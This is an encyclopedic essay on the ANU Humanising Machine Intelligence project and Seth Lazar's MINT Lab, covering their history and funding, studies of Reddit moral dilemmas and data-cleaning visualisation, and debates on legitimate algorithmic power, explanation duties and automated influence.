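# Humanising Machine Intelligence and the MINT Lab: philosophy and politics of AI from the Australian National University

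## The project, its people and what followed it

Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI) was a research project at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. It started in 2019 and brought together philosophers, computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists to ask how AI systems could be made morally and democratically acceptable. Its first leader, the philosopher Seth Lazar, later founded a smaller group, the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, which opened at ANU in April 2022 and now belongs to Johns Hopkins University in the United States.

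Machine learning gets a computer to pick up patterns from data, instead of having people write out every rule by hand. A language model is a machine-learning system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, which lets it write and answer questions. Normative theory is the part of philosophy concerned with what people ought to do or value, and why.

### The pitch, the launch and "Australian values"

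ANU set up its Grand Challenges scheme in 2017 to fund research on problems too big for any one discipline. According to ANU, Brian Schmidt, then vice-chancellor, thought the university's small size helped because its researchers could work together without fragmenting. The scheme eventually funded five projects. HMI was on artificial intelligence, and the others were on personalised medicine, the energy transition, social cohesion and Indigenous health.

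On 19 September 2018, four teams pitched for a single grant, with HMI presenting first. *Humanising Machine Intelligence* (2018), a Higher Education Whisperer blog post from the event, describes the idea as sharing some ground with ANU's existing 3A Institute. HMI won the grant. Because the team formed in 2018 and the grant began in 2019, accounts give either year as the project's start.

Humanising Machine Intelligence launched publicly on 9 August 2019 in Manning Clark Hall. The ANU School of Philosophy had invited Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Santa Clara University and Google, to give the keynote. According to the project's published summary, Vallor argued that technology should make people better at acting morally rather than do their moral reasoning for them. This challenged the project's hope of programming moral considerations into machines, but its research plan kept that aim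 alongside the aim of helping people act more morally.

The university promised HMI over A$1.5 million a year for at least three years. Lazar's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the total grant as A$5.5 million.

ANU announced the project as a way of designing "Australian values" into AI, which raises the question of whose values those are. Lazar said in the same announcement that the project did not assume a particular list. Australians disagree about morality, and they settle their disagreements through voting, public discussion, press scrutiny and review. He said AI should go through the same process and that "the values we build in should be democratically legitimate". His argument relied on a premise from the mission statement, ANU's *Humanising Machine Intelligence*, that AI cannot be morally neutral because people choose the data it learns from and the goals it pursues.

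So the phrase referred more to a procedure than to a set of values, which answers the worry about parochialism. But a vote can settle what a government does about a disputed question without persuading the people who lost. A year later, the project was telling prospective students that its systems should advance "values that we all endorse". That standard is far harder to meet than settling a question by vote in a society as divided as the one Lazar had described.

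### Four themes

Humanising Machine Intelligence laid out four research themes in that 2020 prospectus for doctoral students. For each theme, the project planned to first find out how existing systems behave and what goes wrong, then answer the foundational questions this raises, and finally design something better.

The governance theme was about how governments and companies exercise power through data and AI. The prospectus distinguished just power, which does the right things, from legitimate power, which must also respond to the will of the people under it. Lazar took up this distinction in his later theory of power. The legal scholar Will Bateman wrote policy papers for HMI on auditing and registering the algorithms that public bodies use.

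Personalisation meant tailoring adverts, prices and news feeds to the individual. According to the prospectus, its purpose is to change people's behaviour for profit or power, even when it does so through recommendations that delight them. HMI researchers had already looked at how YouTube's recommendations lead viewers towards more extreme political opinions. They were also starting to treat attention as a good that a platform can share out fairly or unfairly, much as a society does with money. They wanted to know, for instance, whether an insurer could tailor its prices without discriminating, and did not aim to abolish personalisation.

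Algorithmic ethics included the study of machines that act without a person approving each step, such as robots and autonomous vehicles. According to the prospectus, AI researchers have a sequential decision theory, a mathematical account of how to choose well when each choice alters later options, but moral philosophers had no counterpart to it. An engineer who wanted a robot to plan ethically over time therefore had little to formalise. Researchers would first have to settle whether such a machine should aim at the moral truth or give due weight to people's disagreement about it, and whether it should meet the standard we apply to a human in the same situation or a higher one.

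Vallor's argument belonged to the last theme, human-AI interaction. A system that would produce excellent results with perfectly rational operators may do harm with real ones, who have biases and habits. Working with machines also changes people. According to the prospectus, relying on automated decisions might erode moral skill, the practised ability to notice what matters morally and respond well.

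### Who ran it

In 2020 HMI had ten chief investigators, nine research fellows and three PhD students. Besides Lazar, the investigators included the philosophers Colin Klein and Katie Steele, the sociologist Jenny Davis, the international relations scholar Toni Erskine and the computer scientist Lexing Xie. The group met weekly, alternating between a public seminar and working sessions on the four themes. HMI also ran courses, including one in the second half of 2020 in which a computer science class learned techniques for decision-making under uncertainty alongside the moral and sociological implications of such decisions.

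Lazar led the project from 2018 to 2021 and stepped down to take up a fellowship from the Australian Research Council, the country's main public funder of research outside medicine. By April 2023 Xie was director. UT Austin's *Humanising Machine Intelligence at the Australian National University* (2023), an announcement of a talk by Xie, puts the group by then at more than 40 faculty, postdoctoral researchers and PhD students. That is nearly double the 2020 figure, though the two counts may define membership differently.

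Xie's talk presented two papers that show how the computing side of HMI approached a philosophical problem. Neither is purely an HMI product. Both acknowledge comments from the project and list Australian Research Council grants as their funding, and the talk announcement refers to research that HMI "enabled or accelerated".

### Moral dilemmas from Reddit

Philosophers often discuss stark dilemmas that most people never face, such as whether to sacrifice one stranger to save five. In *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) studied more ordinary ones, such as how to deal with difficult in-laws at a wedding. They used posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters tag their answers to show whether they think the poster is at fault, the poster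 is not, everyone is, no one is, or more information is needed. After 18 hours, a bot makes the tag on the highest-scoring comment the official verdict.

The researchers gathered posts from June 2013 to April 2020 and, after filtering, kept 108,307 of them with almost nine million comments. Six of the researchers first tried sorting a small sample by hand, reading 20 posts each and making up category labels, but they agreed only about 30% of the time. They then used a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation, which ignores word order, finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same posts, and gives each post a probability of belonging to each group. By a standard statistical measure, the fit was best with about 40 groups, but several of those were huge and uninformative, so the team used 70 instead. Three annotators independently named each group. They chose identical words for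 17 groups and near-synonyms for 41, settled another nine by discussion, and left three unnamed. After merging duplicates, they had 47 named topics, which covered 93.5% of the posts up to the end of 2019.

To test whether people outside the team would recognise these topics, the researchers paid 285 people to read posts and pick fitting topics from the model's top four, or "none of the above". On posts from 2020, which the model had not learned from, participants chose its first topic 59.2% of the time and at least one of its first two 81.9% of the time. In another version, the researchers replaced the third and fourth topics with random ones, and participants picked each of those only about 8% of the time. The topics seem to reflect real features of the posts, and a typical dilemma needs two of them, such as family and money.

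The pairs are where the philosophy comes in. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often two topics k and k′ occur together compared with chance:

PMI(k, k′) = log₂ [ p(k, k′) / ( p(k) p(k′) ) ]

A positive value means that the pair is more common than it would be if the topics were independent. The values were positive for race and jokes and for children and religion, as one would guess. They were also positive for restaurants and music and for race and food, although food, music and restaurants are hardly moral subjects in themselves. The researchers suggested that moral trouble can arise from a combination of ordinary things, against a background of social expectations, and that the line philosophers draw between morality and mere etiquette may be less sharp than many suppose. The idea is attractive, but this measure alone can't support it. Every post in the collection is about a conflict,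 so we can't tell whether restaurants and music go together more in disputes than in stories where nobody is upset.

The team also used a dictionary of about 2,000 words, sorted under five "moral foundations" (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity), and found that posters and judges often stressed different foundations. People writing about family and religion tended to invoke both loyalty and sanctity, while the winning comments concentrated on sanctity. This finding also needs care, because 43% of the winning comments contained no word from the dictionary, against 5.3% of posts. One such comment scolded an employer for firing a bereaved worker without first giving him a chance to improve, which is plainly a complaint about fairness. Comments are also shorter than posts, which may explain some of the apparent narrowing of moral concern.

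The collection later became material for an experiment. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), Chen, Shin and colleagues, including Xie, Klein and other members of the original team, took 135 of the dilemmas and gave two each to 2,159 participants. Participants recorded a verdict and how confident they were. They then saw what share of Reddit users agreed with them, how certain each side sounded, or both, while a control group did an unrelated labelling task. Everyone then judged the dilemmas again, without having seen any arguments about them.

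In the control group, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person switched verdict or lost confidence, compared with 15.9% among people who saw how divided Reddit was. The same display also made some people more confident. Of the judgments that still had room to gain confidence, 25.9% did so, compared with 8.6% in the control group. Judgments weakened 27.3% of the time when the participant turned out to be in the minority and 7.9% of the time when in the majority. This difference is a correlation, since the experimenters randomly assigned the displays but could not assign opinions. When participants saw both kinds of information, greater confidence on their own side was still associated with less weakening, but their opponents' confidence no longer had a clear association with it. Chen and colleagues point out that this could help a minority that is right to hold its ground, but could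 equally protect a mistake from correction. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, because everyday dilemmas rarely have a known right answer.

### A picture of how data changes

The other piece of work concerns a much earlier stage, when raw data is cleaned before anyone trains a model. Someone has to delete duplicates, fill gaps and set cut-offs. These choices can alter the results, but they are usually visible only in the code. *Smallset Timelines* (Lucchesi, Kuhnert and colleagues, 2022) introduces a figure that shows them in a kind of cartoon strip of the dataset as it changes.

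An analyst adds short comments to a script in the programming language R or Python to mark the moments worth showing. The software then picks a few rows (five to fifteen are recommended), draws them as a small table at each of those moments, and colours the cells that the script has added, edited or deleted. The analyst writes a caption under each snapshot to say what happened and, ideally, why. Writing the captions is partly meant to make analysts go back over their own decisions.

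The choice of rows is trickier than it looks. Picking by hand invites cherry-picking, and a random sample can easily miss a step that touches few rows. The researchers therefore turned it into an optimisation problem. Let zᵢ be 1 if row i is in the picture and 0 otherwise, let cᵢₕ be 1 if cleaning step h alters row i, and let qᵢₗ count the cells in which rows i and l end up looking different. The software then looks for K rows that

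maximise Σᵢₗ zᵢ qᵢₗ zₗ, subject to Σᵢ zᵢ = K and Σᵢ zᵢ cᵢₕ > 0 for every step h.

In words: every step must show up at least once, and the rows should differ from one another as much as possible.

Lucchesi and colleagues used two case studies to argue that readers need this information. The first used NASA data for predicting software faults. One published procedure for cleaning this data recommends 18 checks for implausible values, and another recommends 20. The extra checks remove rows, so readers can't repeat a paper's work if all they know is that "the checks" were run. The second used 2015 census survey data on income. With a threshold of $36,000, 43.8% of Californian women in the dataset counted as high earners. When the researchers kept the threshold but stopped excluding people who had earned $100 or less or had reported no weekly work, the share fell to 29.4%. Prediction models trained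 on the different versions also differed in one measure of fairness between men and women, significantly in California but not in Connecticut or Utah. Cleaning decisions can therefore sometimes matter a good deal, but the researchers did not test whether the figure helps readers spot them.

### The end of the Grand Challenge

On 22 November 2023, more than 150 people gathered at the National Film and Sound Archive in Canberra for the finale of the Grand Challenges scheme. Davis spoke for HMI. The mood was celebratory, although Kate Reynolds, speaking for the social cohesion project, said that research across disciplines sounds simple but is hard in practice.

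HMI held its own workshop the following month to mark its achievements since 2019 and discuss its future, according to Humanising Machine Intelligence's *News*. This is presumably the event described in Higher Education Whisperer's *AI in Society* (2023), a blog post of 13 December that lists sessions on the Reddit dilemmas, AI in the art museum and robots that make decisions with humans in the loop.

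The Integrated AI Network, with Xie as director, followed HMI at ANU. It is fair to call it HMI's successor, since ANU's profile of the doctoral researcher Xueyin Zha describes it as "formerly the Humanising Machine Intelligence Grand Challenge". The network has a broader scope than HMI, which focused on how to make AI morally acceptable. It lists ethics and regulation among its areas, along with biomedicine, climate change, computer vision and creative work with AI.

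### The MINT Lab

The narrower question went with Lazar. The MINT Lab opened in April 2022 with a public lecture by the writer Jamie Susskind, in the same month that Lazar's fellowship began. HMI had run on one large grant from its own university. MINT has depended mostly on outside money, much of it awarded to Lazar alone:

| Year of award | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Australian Research Council | A$1,020,698 | Lazar's fellowship on power and legitimate AI |
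| 2022 | Australian Research Council | A$495,000, plus A$350,000 from the insurer IAG and A$100,000 from ANU | Socially responsible insurance |
| 2023 | AI2050 | US$50,000 | Building up the "normative philosophy of computing" as a field |
| 2024 | OpenAI | US$50,000 | A "moral conscience" for AI agents |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing | US$480,000 | Sociotechnical AI safety |
| 2024 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | US$999,886 | Effects of language model agents on society |
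| 2024 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology | US$500,000 | Tools for sociotechnical AI safety |

The four 2024 awards total about US$2 million and show where the lab was heading. Each concerns either language model agents (systems that act through software tools as well as producing text) or what MINT Lab calls sociotechnical AI safety, which combines technical work on the dangers of AI with the study of the people and institutions around it. OpenAI, whose products fall within the lab's subject, has paid for a small part of the lab's research through its grant.

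The MINT Lab's website lists 23 people, ten of whom are visitors. Daniel Kilov manages the lab. Most of the permanent members are philosophers, several with a second field such as cognitive science or law. Some of the lab's alumni, including Claire Benn and Damian Clifford, had previously worked in HMI.

The lab also took part in a consortium on philosophy, AI and society that met at Harvard in 2022 and at Stanford and Oxford in 2023, then held workshops on sociotechnical AI safety at Stanford and in Rio de Janeiro. With the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, it organised a symposium on AI and democratic freedoms. In February 2026, alongside a conference on safe and ethical AI, it co-organised two workshops, on normative competence and on redesigning democratic institutions for advanced AI.

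Lazar's own move to Johns Hopkins dates from 2026, although the lab's website places the move in January 2025. He lists his ANU professorship as running until 2026, describes himself as an "incoming" professor at Johns Hopkins from that year, and notes that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology grant will start only when he arrives. *Lazar from ANU to Johns Hopkins School of Government and Policy*, published on the philosophy news blog Leiter Reports in June 2026, reported that he had accepted the offer and would start that fall. His new school is in Washington, DC, while most of the university is in Baltimore.

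## When power exercised through AI is legitimate

Lazar developed HMI's distinction between just and legitimate power into a theory in a series of papers from the early 2020s. The theory explains how people could have a fair complaint about an AI system even when its decisions are good.

### Power, authority and influence

Political theorists distinguish "power to", the ability to get things done, from "power over" someone else. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) concentrates on power over. By Lazar's definition, A has power over B when A "can significantly affect the interests, options, beliefs and desires" of B, and B can't do the same to A. Suppose Alice wants Bob to hand over his employer's secrets. She could break his arm, which damages his interests, or threaten to break it, which changes his options. She could also show him evidence that releasing the secrets would benefit society,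 which influences his beliefs and desires.

If honest persuasion counts as power, the definition is very broad, so it matters how much power someone has. Lazar measures power by its degree (how strongly A can affect B), scope (how much of B's life A can affect) and concentration (how many people A has such power over). Someone who can shift each voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent has little power over any one voter, but may have a great deal over an evenly divided electorate.

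He defines Automatic Authorities as "automated computational systems used to exercise power over us". These systems largely determine what people may know and have, and which options they have. The idea goes back to his time at HMI. *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, a handout with HMI's web address on it, has almost the same definition. One of his examples is COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending and informs bail decisions in the United States. If the head of the company behind it prefers one measure of fairness to another, that choice affects thousands of cases across many jurisdictions. Previously, nobody could have had such an effect without going through legislatures and courts.

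In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) defines authority as the right to exercise power, and legitimacy as exercising power within the constraints that apply to it. In everyday speech, "legitimate" tends to cover both. Despite its name, an Automatic Authority may have no authority in Lazar's sense.

Lazar also distinguishes governing from merely influencing people. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) defines governing as deciding on, implementing and, where necessary, enforcing the norms that make an institution or community what it is. A platform that blocks pirated films is governing, because it is implementing a rule. Showing people a targeted advert is also an exercise of power, since it works on their desires, but the aim is only to sell something. Lazar's standards are strictest for governing.

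### Three separate tests

Lazar thinks power over people is suspect whatever its purpose. If A has power over B, A might wrongfully interfere in B's life, and that risk limits B's freedom. The two also stand in a hierarchy, which undermines their equality. And if A has power over B, C and D, the four are not running their shared affairs together.

Good results can outweigh these objections, as they may when a government takes emergency powers against a grave threat. But the objections remain, and Lazar thinks we should answer them rather than outweigh them whenever we can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. We answer them by making sure the power passes three tests, which he calls "what", "how" and "who".

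The "what" test is whether the power serves a justified end. The "how" test is whether the powerful follow proper procedures. They should have no more power than they need, follow rules that people can know in advance, treat like cases alike, let people see and contest the evidence against them, and face removal if they persistently abuse their position. The "who" test is whether they have the right to exercise the power. Lazar thinks the right to exercise governing power has to come from the governed, through democratic procedures.

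Two of his examples show how an organisation can do well on one test and fail another. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities wanted smartphone apps to help trace infected people's contacts. The apps needed the cooperation of Google and Apple, which chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not feed into manual contact tracing. Lazar objects that even if the companies struck the right balance, the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democracies. He makes a similar point about the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but it exists only because Facebook decided on its own to create it.

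Some philosophers reject the "who" test and hold that using power wisely is enough to give someone a right to it. Lazar replies that people living under a wise and kind dictator would still have good reason to overthrow him, simply because he is a dictator. This will not persuade anyone who values political equality only for its results. He can offer them only the practical argument that power without legitimacy is unlikely to be used wisely for long.

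### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically sent thousands of debt notices to people who, by its calculations, had been overpaid welfare benefits. It relied on income averaging, which spreads a person's earnings evenly over a period. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no income, averaging over the year would make it appear that they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they earned nothing and were entitled to benefits.

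Lazar uses Robodebt to illustrate the "how" test. He writes that a class action against the government revealed the averaging rule had been "explicitly deemed unconstitutional in the 1990s". His argument would work as well with the weaker claim that the agency had no legal right to use the rule. Proper procedure means applying the rules that bind you, and Robodebt applied one it "had no business applying".

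He does not apply the other two tests to the scheme, but his framework extends to them easily. On the "what" test, recovering money the state paid out by mistake is a reasonable aim, but the scheme served it badly. It demanded money from people who did not owe it, and Lazar notes that the errors fell disproportionately on those who could least afford them. If averaging had happened to produce the right debt every time, the results would have been fine, but the agency would still have been claiming money under a rule it had no right to use, and only luck would have protected people from false debts.

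The result of the "who" test is mixed, because the right body was in charge but exceeded its authority. An elected government has the authority to run a welfare system, whereas Google and Apple had none over public health. But that authority covers applying the law, not changing it while automating it. A single defect can therefore make a system fail two tests, even though the tests assess different things.

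### The algorithmic city

Robodebt was a case of a state acting on its citizens. In his January 2023 lectures at Stanford, described in MINT Lab's *Tanner Lectures*, Lazar turned to the systems that mediate between citizens. The first lecture became *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2025), published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*.

The "algorithmic city" is Lazar's shorthand for all the social relations that run through algorithmic intermediaries, such as social media feeds, online marketplaces, messaging apps and chatbots. These systems both carry and shape people's dealings with each other. A program that advises a judge on bail is not an algorithmic intermediary, because the judge and the defendant do not deal with each other through it.

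An intermediary gives its owners power over its users, such as the power to ruin a business by changing search rankings. It also affects the power users have over each other, for example by making it easier or harder for a crowd to harass someone. Over time, it can change wider institutions such as markets, friendship and public debate.

Lazar accepts that go-betweens have always had power. Matchmakers and brokers can adapt to the people they deal with, but they can only deal with a limited number. Language and law shape millions of lives, but nobody can rewrite a language at will, and laws usually change slowly. Algorithmic intermediaries combine the adaptability of the matchmaker with the reach of the law. Mark Zuckerberg could decide to reduce the spread of divisive political posts on Facebook, and the change would affect billions of relationships. Because someone could use this power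 differently, it is also easier to criticise than the power of an economic system or a language.

This power can undermine all three of Lazar's democratic values. Users are less free if the owners can interfere with them unpredictably, they are not the owners' equals if they can't hold the owners to account, and they are not governing themselves if a company sets the terms on which they interact. Lazar still thinks this power should exist, because people will not give up the services and someone has to stop the strong from preying on the weak within them. He also sees a chance to redesign social institutions that have long resisted reform.

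Lazar defends these demanding standards against the objection that the stakes are too low, since losing a Google account is nothing like being conscripted. He agrees that degree matters, but points out that small effects add up. A platform's choices about which posts to promote can damage a whole country's public debate, even though removing one post may hardly matter.

### Rules that nobody can break

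Laws usually leave people able to disobey and threaten them with a penalty if they do, but software can make disobedience impossible. Lazar calls this pre-emptive governance. For example, when users of Meta's virtual world Horizons complained of groping, the company put an invisible boundary around each avatar, the figure that represents a user, so that others could not get close enough to touch it.

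Lazar's most extreme example is Pre-Emptopolis, an imagined virtual society where people spend most of their lives and the software makes every forbidden act impossible. Obedience is unnecessary there, but we would still want to know what entitles the designers to decide what everyone else can do. It would make no sense to ask whether they had authority if authority were only the right to make laws and force people to follow them. Lazar concludes that theories of authority should start from the right to govern, of which the right to coerce is only one part.

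Pre-Emptopolis also shows what he calls the "accidental virtues" of law. A government that relies on people to follow its laws has to tell them what the laws are, which gives them the chance to object. They can also protest by disobeying openly. Software can work without publicity or cooperation, so designers have to add both deliberately.

Lazar points out that when AI companies train chatbots, which they describe as aligning models with human values, they also govern users by deciding which requests the chatbots will refuse. When he wrote, the "constitution" that Anthropic used to train its model Claude was an unranked mixture of principles, some from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and some from Apple's terms of service. Weighing them was largely left to the model, so Lazar argues that the model exercises power as well as the company. Human officials also use discretion, but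 we can choose them and hold them to account. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that explains its reasons and sets priorities for cases where aims conflict. This addresses the lack of ranking, but the company still decides what the document contains, so the question of who should exercise this power remains.

### Is this power really new?

The philosopher Renée Jørgensen agrees with Lazar that designing these systems is a form of governing. In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City* (Jørgensen 2023), she questions his starting point and the contrast he draws with law. Lazar starts by asking what entitles rulers to rule, whereas she would start by asking which options the governed need to avoid oppression. Feminist philosophers such as Iris Marion Young have long worked this way, and their approach also covers harms that no single ruler causes.

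She then argues that law makes things impossible too. Some options, such as being married or holding public office, exist only because a social practice creates them. A state can take such an option away from people without threatening them, by declining to recognise them. Jørgensen gives two examples in which the people affected had no rule to break in protest: American women could not get credit in their own names until 1974, and the Italian city of Padua retroactively removed non-gestational mothers in same-sex couples from their children's birth certificates.

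General-purpose abilities such as speech are hard to control both offline and online. In China, protesters held up blank sheets of paper in the street, while online supporters got past the filters by posting long blocks of text that repeated the characters for "good" and "yes". Jørgensen concludes that how hard an option is to control depends on the kind of option it is, not on whether the control is through law or software.

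She also questions Lazar's claim that software can't be as neutral as law. He argues that designers must enable everything users do, and so partly endorse it, whereas a law can leave a matter unaddressed. But letting people post text on a platform does not mean endorsing every sentence they write, and a law that doesn't address whether two women can both be a child's parents is not neutral on that question.

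These examples seriously weaken the contrast between law and software. The three tests still apply, and arguably to more cases, since legal omissions now need justifying as well. Jørgensen herself accepts that automated censorship leaves fewer officials who might quietly decline to enforce a rule. In a 2024 preprint that postdates her comments, Lazar describes the difference in neutrality as one of degree, which is easier to defend. His full response is due in *The Algorithmic City*, a book that Johns Hopkins University's page *Seth Lazar* lists for 2026.

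### Why the public is owed an explanation

People can't apply the "how" and "who" tests to a system they know nothing about. Lazar's argument for a duty to explain can be set out in five steps:

1. When the stakes are high, governing people through computational systems is justified only if it passes the "how" and "who" tests, unless some extremely valuable goal overrides them.
2. Power can pass these tests only if the people who authorise it are able to find out whether it does. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement.
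3. To find out, they need to understand how the system reaches decisions and who is responsible for them.
4. Giving people this understanding is what it means to explain the system.
5. Those who govern through such systems must therefore be able to explain them to the political community.

The argument depends mostly on the publicity requirement. Lazar supports it by comparing authorisation to consent, which counts for little if you don't know what you are agreeing to. He also imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. Since you have no way to check that this person is a constable, Lazar thinks the constable has no authority over you and that the town has failed to grant it.

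The example is persuasive about authority, but it is less clear that a government that follows all its rules in secret fails the "how" test. Lazar replies that whether people are equals depends partly on whether they can tell that they are. It would also be enough to reply, more modestly, that people can't hold officials to rules if they can't check whether those rules are followed, and that accountability is part of the "how" test.

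The duty requires that a reasonably competent citizen be able to learn which rules and data a system uses, whether a small change in the data would reverse a decision, which people made the important design choices, and who authorised them. It does not require anyone to explain the inner workings of a neural network. In Robodebt, the crucial fact was that the agency was averaging incomes, which people can understand without expertise in machine learning.

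*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) argues that individuals have a right to explanation. Lazar thinks this is compatible with his own argument, but he thinks officials owe explanations primarily to the political community. Officials need not explain every decision, as long as they could if asked. Where openness would help people cheat or help an enemy in war, officials can explain the system privately to elected representatives.

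A common objection is that accuracy matters more, since most patients would choose a mysterious treatment over a well-understood one that works less well. Lazar answers that doctors can test treatments in trials and that their interests usually match their patients'. With bail, nobody can know what a detained defendant would have done if released, and he says randomised trials are inconceivable. That goes too far, because a court could test a program's average effect by randomly choosing which judges see its predictions and comparing the results. But such a trial would not show whether the program used permissible evidence or who had approved it.

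### The case against a right to explanation

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), both research affiliates of the MINT Lab, challenge such a right directly. They consider a right to have a particular official decision explained, a right based on the idea that the state owes citizens reasons they can accept, and a right to an explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to get what we want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on the natural or social sciences.

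The right to an explanation of a whole system is closest to Lazar's position, and Karlan and Kugelberg do disagree with him about it. He thinks legitimate government is impossible without such explanations. They think cases where only an explanation will do, such as when nothing else would catch an unjustified decision, are "too rare and scattered" to support a right.

Still, neither position would require an explanation of every automated decision, and both judge explanations by the further goods they secure. Lazar can also answer the charge that he singles out algorithms, because the duty to explain that he defends applies to governing power of any kind. On his view, a ministry that governs using an epidemic model, for example, must be able to explain that too. But this answer commits him to a much wider duty than the one people usually have in mind when they call for explainable AI.

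Robodebt could support either side. A class action exposed the averaging rule, so one might say that citizens need good access to the courts more than they need a right to explanation. Lazar could reply that the lawsuit helped because it forced the government to explain itself, and that people should not have to sue to find out which rule the state is applying to them.

### What kind of explanation helps

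The Oxford political theorist Zeynep Pamuk accepts that governments should explain themselves, but objects that accounts like Lazar's ignore what makes an explanation good. This is a little unfair to Lazar, who lists what citizens should be able to learn. The more important part of Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* discusses how explanations can shift power.

Counterfactual explanations tell people what would have changed their result. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must change to keep their child. They might have to stop drinking or move house, without learning why this would help or whether something easier would do. The explanation helps them get what they want, but it also gives the state more power over how they live. Publishing technical details, by contrast, mainly empowers the experts who can understand them.

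Lazar recommends counterfactuals for another purpose, to check whether a system would have treated someone differently if, say, their race had been different. Pamuk's objection doesn't really apply to that use. The two do disagree about what the public needs most. Pamuk wants governments to justify whole systems, including how they distribute benefits and burdens, by standards that citizens have set politically. Lazar thinks a justification alone is not enough, because it can show that a decision was acceptable without showing how officials reached it or whether they had the right to make it.

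Both kinds of information were missing in one of Pamuk's cases, the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy of March 2025. The policy used AI to look for support for terrorist groups in foreign students' social media accounts. News reports counted 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. The students did not see the evidence against them, and the government did not explain what part AI had played. If the students had been given a list of suspicious phrases, they would have learned something about the "how", but not whether the policy was justified.

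*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) focuses on how officials use AI. It recommends avoiding systems that largely take over decisions and leave humans only to check the output. Officials could still use opaque systems in other roles, even for high-risk decisions, provided they can explain the decision itself.

### Audits and registers

As part of HMI's legal work, Will Bateman wrote with Julia Powles on legal audits of public-sector AI and drafted a model law for registering algorithmic decision systems. The public can learn from a register that a system exists and which body answers for it, which helps with Lazar's "who" test. Auditors can compare the rules in the software with the rules in the law. A register entry that merely recorded an automated debt system would not have revealed the problem with Robodebt, but a competent legal audit before the launch could have caught the averaging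 rule.

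## Influence, attention and moral skill

A welfare agency that sends someone a false debt notice plainly wrongs that person, but it is harder to say who has a complaint when a website shows someone an advert for shoes. Benn and Lazar took up this question in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022), while both were working on HMI. They define automated influence as using AI to collect, combine and analyse people's data, and then to target them with something meant to change their behaviour. This includes search results and news feeds as well as adverts.

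Critics usually object that automated influence invades privacy, exploits people or manipulates them. Each objection has an interactional version, in which a person complains about how somebody treated them, and a structural version, about how the practice affects a society once it is widespread, for instance by changing who holds power and knowledge. Benn and Lazar think critics have relied too heavily on the interactional version.

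### Three complaints

Suppose a company knows which music, podcasts and websites you like. You may not mind anyone knowing these things, but a model trained on other people's data can use them to guess your sexuality. Benn and Lazar doubt that you have a basic right to prevent this. You and the website produced the browsing data together, so it isn't yours alone. Controlling any one fact would protect you very little, because the company could usually make the same guess from other facts. They also see nothing wrong in merely drawing a sound conclusion from facts one is entitled to know, although acting on it may be wrong.

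Asking users for consent doesn't help much, because a model may need data from only about a fifth of them. Once that many have agreed, the company can profile everyone else from details they can't withhold, such as their browser and IP address. Refusing gains you almost nothing, and few people can stay off the internet, so clicking "I agree" gives the company little moral permission.

The structural complaint about privacy is stronger. Behavioural data makes money, so companies have a reason to record everything, which leaves people with fewer places where nobody can watch them. Recording everything also gives great power to the few who can see all the data. Benn and Lazar's example is Uber's "God View", a display of every customer's location that the company's founder would turn on as a party trick.

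Benn and Lazar define exploiting someone as using a large advantage in knowledge, power or resources to get terms the person would otherwise never accept. One person's data is worth almost nothing, and that person gets free services in return. Benn and Lazar compare users to millions of people who each sell a collector one piece of a jigsaw. Many of the pieces are duplicates, and the collector must spend a fortune putting the puzzle together. No single seller has much of a grievance, but the sellers together made the picture possible, and the collector alone decides who sees it and what to do with it. A well-organised public would have demanded more of the money and control.

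Manipulating someone means undermining their ability to choose well, for example by preying on a bias or a passing mood. Most targeted advertising only selects who sees a product. Tailoring the message to someone's weaknesses is worse, though ordinary advertisers do that too. Benn and Lazar reviewed research which found that online adverts seldom change what an individual does, especially when the stakes are high, so they judge the wrong done to most individuals to be modest. But they think people have a serious complaint when recommendation algorithms lead them to propagandists who prey on their fears. We can infer little about chatbots from the evidence on adverts, because chatbots can argue with someone at length.

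A forthcoming article, *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, looks for the harm of such systems in their effects on people's values. It likewise rejects the alternative argument that users have little or no control over how these systems influence them.

### One advert, then ten million

If a company advertises running shoes to a woman who has been reading about marathons, and this raises the chance she will buy them by one in a thousand, she will almost certainly do what she would have done anyway. At worst, she ends up with shoes she didn't need. She has no serious complaint about privacy, exploitation or manipulation.

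Now the company shows the advert to ten million people like her. If each of them independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being swayed, the company can expect about 10,000 extra sales, with a standard deviation of about 100. It can predict the total very accurately without knowing which people it will sway. When the influence is manipulative, Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation. Selling more shoes this way matters little, but persuading 10,000 people not to vote could decide a close election.

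Rivals and regulators can watch a television advert and answer it, but perhaps only the platform knows who saw a targeted advert and whether it worked. Scale alone can't be the objection to targeted adverts, because television adverts reach millions too. Benn and Lazar add that the mere suspicion of manipulation is harmful. If you thought some of your neighbours might be remote-controlled robots, you would find it hard to discuss politics with any of them in good faith, even if none were.

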